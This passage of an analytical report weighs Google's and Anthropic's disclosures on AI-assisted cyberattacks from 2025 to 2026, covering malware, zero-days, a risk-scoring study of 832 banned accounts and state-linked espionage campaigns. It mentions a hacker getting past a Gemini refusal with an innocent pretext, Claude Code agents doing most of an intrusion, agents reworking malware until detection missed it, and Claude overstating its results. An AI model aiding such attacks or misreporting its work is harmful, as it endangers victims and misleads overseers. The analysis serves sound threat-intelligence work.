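Google's assessment of the danger did change from one update to the next. In January 2025 it wrote that AI was useful to attackers but "not yet the game-changer" that some people described. Hackers were working faster, but Google saw no sign of new capabilities. Their attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards had been basic and unsuccessful. Sergey Shykevich of the security firm Check Point told TechTarget that his company was seeing much the same.

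By November 2025, Google said that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Sandra Joyce, who runs Google Threat Intelligence, wrote more cautiously that they were "experimenting with deploying" it. Her wording fits the evidence better. Google had seen three of the five malware families in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. The only one it tied to Gemini was experimental and could not yet break into anything.

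In the same update, Google repeatedly wrote that the misuse of Gemini itself resembled what it had found in January. In one worse case, a China-linked hacker got past a refusal by giving an innocent-sounding reason for the question. But if Google had looked only at Gemini, as it did for the January tallies, its overall conclusion in November would probably have been close to the one in January.

Google took a milder tone again in its February 2026 update, saying it had not seen state-backed hackers or influence groups achieve any breakthrough. But it had begun to connect prompts to attacks. The group UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

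In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Criminals planned to use this one on a large scale, but Google told the maker and may have stopped them in time. An attacker would have needed a valid login to use the exploit.

Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model, though it did not think the model was Gemini. Its evidence was mainly the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, which would be the more worrying skill. Google supported the claim that a model found the flaw partly by arguing that language models are good at spotting flaws of this type.

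In September 2026, according to Riley, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. Two months later it had seen one in use. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that the system watched for security fixes in common software, worked out what each fix had repaired, and attacked sites that had not yet installed it. The victims appeared to be mainly French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a state.

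Neither case would have increased a count like the one in January 2025, because criminals were behind the zero-day and Google has not linked the automated attack to any government.

Google came to judge the threat as more serious, but it was also drawing on more sources. Its November 2025 update drew on what it called the "broader threat landscape", and by May 2026 it was also citing the work of Mandiant, its unit that companies call in after a break-in. Analysts found the automated attack system on an exposed server, where the hackers had connected it to several models. Part of the apparent escalation may therefore come from Google's use of more sources.

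I doubt this explains all of it. Google already owned Mandiant in 2024 and was watching underground forums, so its analysts would probably have noticed if malware that relied on AI had been common. The models have also become much better at finding and exploiting flaws since then.

In its November 2026 update, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, as Otto reported. This is consistent with AI making such flaws easier to find, but the count includes every exploited zero-day, whether or not AI was involved, and August is only one month.

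Google also sells protection against these attacks. On the day of the November 2026 update, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short post that discussed the shift to autonomous attacks alongside a Gemini-based security product. Google's commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to the individual cases than to phrases such as "critical inflection point", but not a reason to disbelieve the findings.

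## Anthropic: a few detailed cases and a study of 832 accounts

Anthropic gives no running total of its published cases, so anyone who wants one has to count them.

| Report | Cases | Type | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 4 | 2 cyber, 1 influence, 1 recruitment scam | Mostly not given |
| August 2025 | About 10 | Hacking, extortion and fraud | North Korea (2), China, Britain and others |
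| November 2025 | 1 | Cyber | China |
| September 2026 | 44 | Seven areas | China (16), Russia (5), Iran (5), others (13), withheld (5) |

The jump to 44 is weak evidence that misuse grew. The latest report covers nine months, and 18 of its cases concern weapons, biology or distillation, which the 2025 reports did not cover. The 44 cases divide as follows:

| Area | Cases | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|
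| Cyber operations | 6 | Russia, China, and four criminal or activist groups known mainly by language |
| Influence operations | 9 | Russia (2), Iran, the UAE, Turkey, France, Kenya, Bangladesh, an Iranian exile movement |
| Surveillance | 10 | China (4), Iran (4), Mali, one apparently Israeli-Singaporean company |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | China (3), Russia (2), Yemen |
| Biological misuse | 5 | Withheld |
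| Scams and fraud | 1 | China |
| Distillation | 7 | China (7) |

The total of 44 depends on what counts as a case. Anthropic used one label for four Russian state-media operations, another for three Iranian propaganda operations, a third for three Chinese police and state-security operations, and a fourth for two Iranian surveillance units. Counting these separately gives 52. The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about users who had returned to OpenAI's platform, so it may be in both companies' records, as the A2Z operation is.

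Because Anthropic picks its "most notable and novel" cases, the table can't show how common each kind of misuse is. It lists ten surveillance cases and only one scam, but a dozen smaller scams may have gone unpublished. The one listed was a network of more than 20 dating apps, on which at least 25,000 people chatted with AI personas in two weeks. Similarly, the 16 Chinese cases are 36% of the table, but China's share of all misuse of Claude could be different. Without distillation, China's share of the cases is 24%, and the five biological cases could move it either way.

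Those five cases are also hard to classify as malicious. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm. It banned them after finding that they had got round its regional blocks to do research that could be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic also gives some indication, which is rare, of how much it leaves out: a search of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

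Anthropic rates influence operations on the same Breakout Scale as OpenAI. Of the nine operations, one reached Category 4, three Category 3, three Category 2 and one Category 1. The Category 4 operation supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic with Russian propaganda every day. Anthropic did not rate the ninth, in which staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to write and edit material for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. Anthropic also said that operations backed by state media had the widest genuine reach, so an average of the ratings would leave out one of the operations most likely to have found an audience.

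Anthropic attributes about 190 million distillation exchanges with Claude to five Chinese companies, including 151 million to Alibaba, and names two more companies without giving a total. The totals cover periods too different to rank the companies. Alibaba's is about twelve times DeepSeek's, but it covers May to July, while DeepSeek's covers 14 days, so Alibaba sent only about twice as much per day. Distillation differs from the other areas because the most direct victim is Anthropic itself, although Anthropic argues that the copied models lack Claude's safeguards.

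### How 832 accounts got a risk score

The case studies can't show how common any kind of misuse is, but Anthropic has also published one larger dataset. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They worked from a written summary of each account's activity and recorded 13,873 actions and 482 different techniques.

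An "action" here appears to mean one technique recorded once for one account, since the total averages just under 17 actions per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. If so, a person who wrote fifty pieces of malware would add one malware action to the total, the same as a person who wrote one.

Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the person behind the account, including how clear their intent was, how skilled they seemed and how they avoided detection. Up to 35 more depend on how much the model could contribute to the harm and how the person accessed the model, with the most points for coding tools and direct access through software. The last 30 depend on the actual or potential consequences.

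Guru and colleagues add the three parts, although traditional risk formulas multiply them. Multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim, and Anthropic wants to notice such a person early. Adding is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate first, but it can give a high score to someone who never harmed anyone. The researchers also say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

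### Why the share at medium risk or higher rose

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as evidence consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. The rise is consistent with that, but several other things could have caused it.

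Better detection may have contributed to the rise in serious cases, as Guru and colleagues concede. If investigators got better at spotting hackers who were already inside a victim's network, the data would include more serious cases even without a change in hackers' behavior.

Selection could have had a similar effect. The study included only accounts that Anthropic knew a lot about, and investigators presumably learn most about the cases that worry them most. After the espionage campaign of autumn 2025, they had good reason to look harder for similar ones. The study does not show whether the accounts chosen in each half were equally representative of all the cyber bans.

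Anthropic also released several stronger versions of Claude during the year, and part of the score depends on what the model can contribute. The same request from the same hacker could therefore have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. The higher score would reflect a real increase in risk, but it would not mean that hackers had become more ambitious.

A shift towards coding tools could also have raised scores, since they earn more points. This effect was probably not large, because people who used only the chat window scored about the same as people who used only coding tools.

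Finally, Claude graded each person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, and Anthropic's automated safety classifiers supplied part of the impact score. Guru and colleagues do not state whether the same versions graded both halves of the year. They found that removing the skill grade left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96. But the rise could still be partly due to the grading, because a few extra points for later accounts could move many of them from low to medium without changing the order much. Average scores for each half would help to settle this, but they report only the average for the whole year, 46.8.

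The recorded techniques changed less than the risk ratings. Looking up the user accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft by 6.2%. Building tools such as malware fell by 12%, and phishing by 8.6%. These shifts suggest more work inside networks that hackers have already entered. But the most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median number per account was 16 in both halves. So some of the rise in risk is probably real, but "1.7 times" is not a good measure of how much worse misuse became.

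### Whether there were more hackers

Guru and colleagues also write that more people are using AI for cyber operations. The study's text does not support this, because it never gives the number of accounts in each half.

Without those numbers, we can't tell whether the count of riskier accounts rose or fell. If the 832 accounts were split evenly between the two halves, the number at medium risk or higher rose from about 139 to 233. If 600 were in the first half and 232 in the second, it fell from about 201 to 130. With fewer than about 311 accounts in the second half, the number of riskier accounts fell even though their share rose.

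Anthropic gave Verizon the first 11 months of its data for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. That data covered 793 accounts, or about 72 a month. The twelfth month, included in Anthropic's own study, added only 39, for a total of 832. This doesn't suggest rapid growth, though a single month is weak evidence and Anthropic may not have finished investigating the latest bans. Even a full monthly series would measure how many accounts Anthropic investigated in depth, which depends on its staff as well as on the hackers.

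### Accounts, actions and a misleading 67%

The choice of unit matters as much within the study as it does between companies, because it can make the same activity look alarming or minor. Lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a breached network, was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. It appears in 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, but makes up only 0.7% of the actions, because the hackers who used Claude for it also used Claude for many other things.

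In the study, 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* kept Anthropic's warning that the 832 were "just a subset" of the accounts it banned. Without that warning, readers could easily think that two thirds of all banned accounts developed malware. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so that would mean nearly a million accounts developing malware in six months.

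The 67.3% figure may not hold even for all the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Malware is easy to recognise in a chatbot conversation and to match to a catalogue of techniques. Someone who asked only for vague advice about a target would have been less likely to be included in the study.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored the full 100. Anthropic exposed the group's campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

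The percentage is less exact than it seems. An agent takes hundreds of small steps to explore a network, while the person in charge makes one decision about whom to attack, so counting steps gives the agent a very high share however much the human decisions mattered. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or invented login details that did not work, so part of its share was wasted effort. The company first reported that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

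Security researchers objected that outsiders could check almost none of this. When companies expose a hacking campaign, they usually publish technical indicators, such as the web addresses and files the attackers used, so that others can search their own networks for them. Anthropic's report included none and did not name the victims. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much of what they wanted from models that often frustrated other users.

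The complaint about the lack of indicators was fair. Tentler's doubt is less convincing now that Google has also reported an automated attack system used against real targets. Google's report makes Anthropic's account more plausible but doesn't confirm its figures.

Anthropic's later publications only partly answer the critics. Guru and colleagues gave more detail on what Claude did at each stage and noted that a person directed the final removal of stolen data. They counted 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, and argued that the group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude could carry out successive stages by itself. This is a good argument against judging hackers by how many techniques they use. The score of 100 adds little to it, since Anthropic devised the score itself, probably with this campaign in mind.

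MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* now lists the campaign in the public catalogue, but the entry cites Anthropic's own report, so it isn't independent confirmation. In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for new cases, including web addresses and names of malware. These make the new cases easier to check but don't help settle the dispute over GTG-1002.

### What was different about GTG-20006

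GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, is the best of the new cases for comparison. It mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, European governments and companies that make drones or their parts. Anthropic gave no percentage for Claude's share of the work, but it was much more specific about the damage. The group took email from at least eight organisations, broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Microsoft, which observed the attacks independently, had already described the hotel method in July 2026, which supports part of Anthropic's account.

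The group's AI agents also checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, kept changing the malware until the products missed it, a use of AI that GTG-1002 was not known for. Defenders normally gain time by detecting a tool, because the attackers then have to build another. Anthropic argues that this advantage is disappearing, "at least in theory".

GTG-20006 was not more autonomous overall. People chose each target, and Anthropic places the group in the middle of its range, below several criminals and one activist whose agents worked for hours or days with little supervision. The figures for four of the cases show how little the size of a campaign now depends on who is behind it:

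| Group | Who it seems to be | Organisations targeted | Organisations breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored hackers | About 30 | A small number |
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked hackers | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, two of them students | About 50 | At least 3 |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | At least 14 |

The activist, working alone with stolen access to Claude, got into a third of the targets. Political parties and small media outlets are easier to break into than defence ministries, so this doesn't show that the activist is a better hacker than the Russian group. It's also unclear what Anthropic counts as "targeted". It says GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, but also that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone. The lower figure may leave out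 organisations that the group only scanned.

Anthropic says that none of its September cases depended on an entirely new technique. Verizon took a similar view in its breach report, calling AI's main impact so far "operational", meaning that AI automates and scales up methods that defenders already know how to detect. CGTN (2026) reported that Verizon also warned that this assessment might soon be out of date. Verizon was drawing on Anthropic's data, so its report supports Anthropic's claim less than an independent finding would.

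It also holds only for general methods. The activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. GTG-10007 had agents searching for unknown flaws in security products around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic says the group used its own lab to confirm several flaws in one product. This is stronger evidence than Google had for its zero-day in May that AI can help hackers find new flaws.
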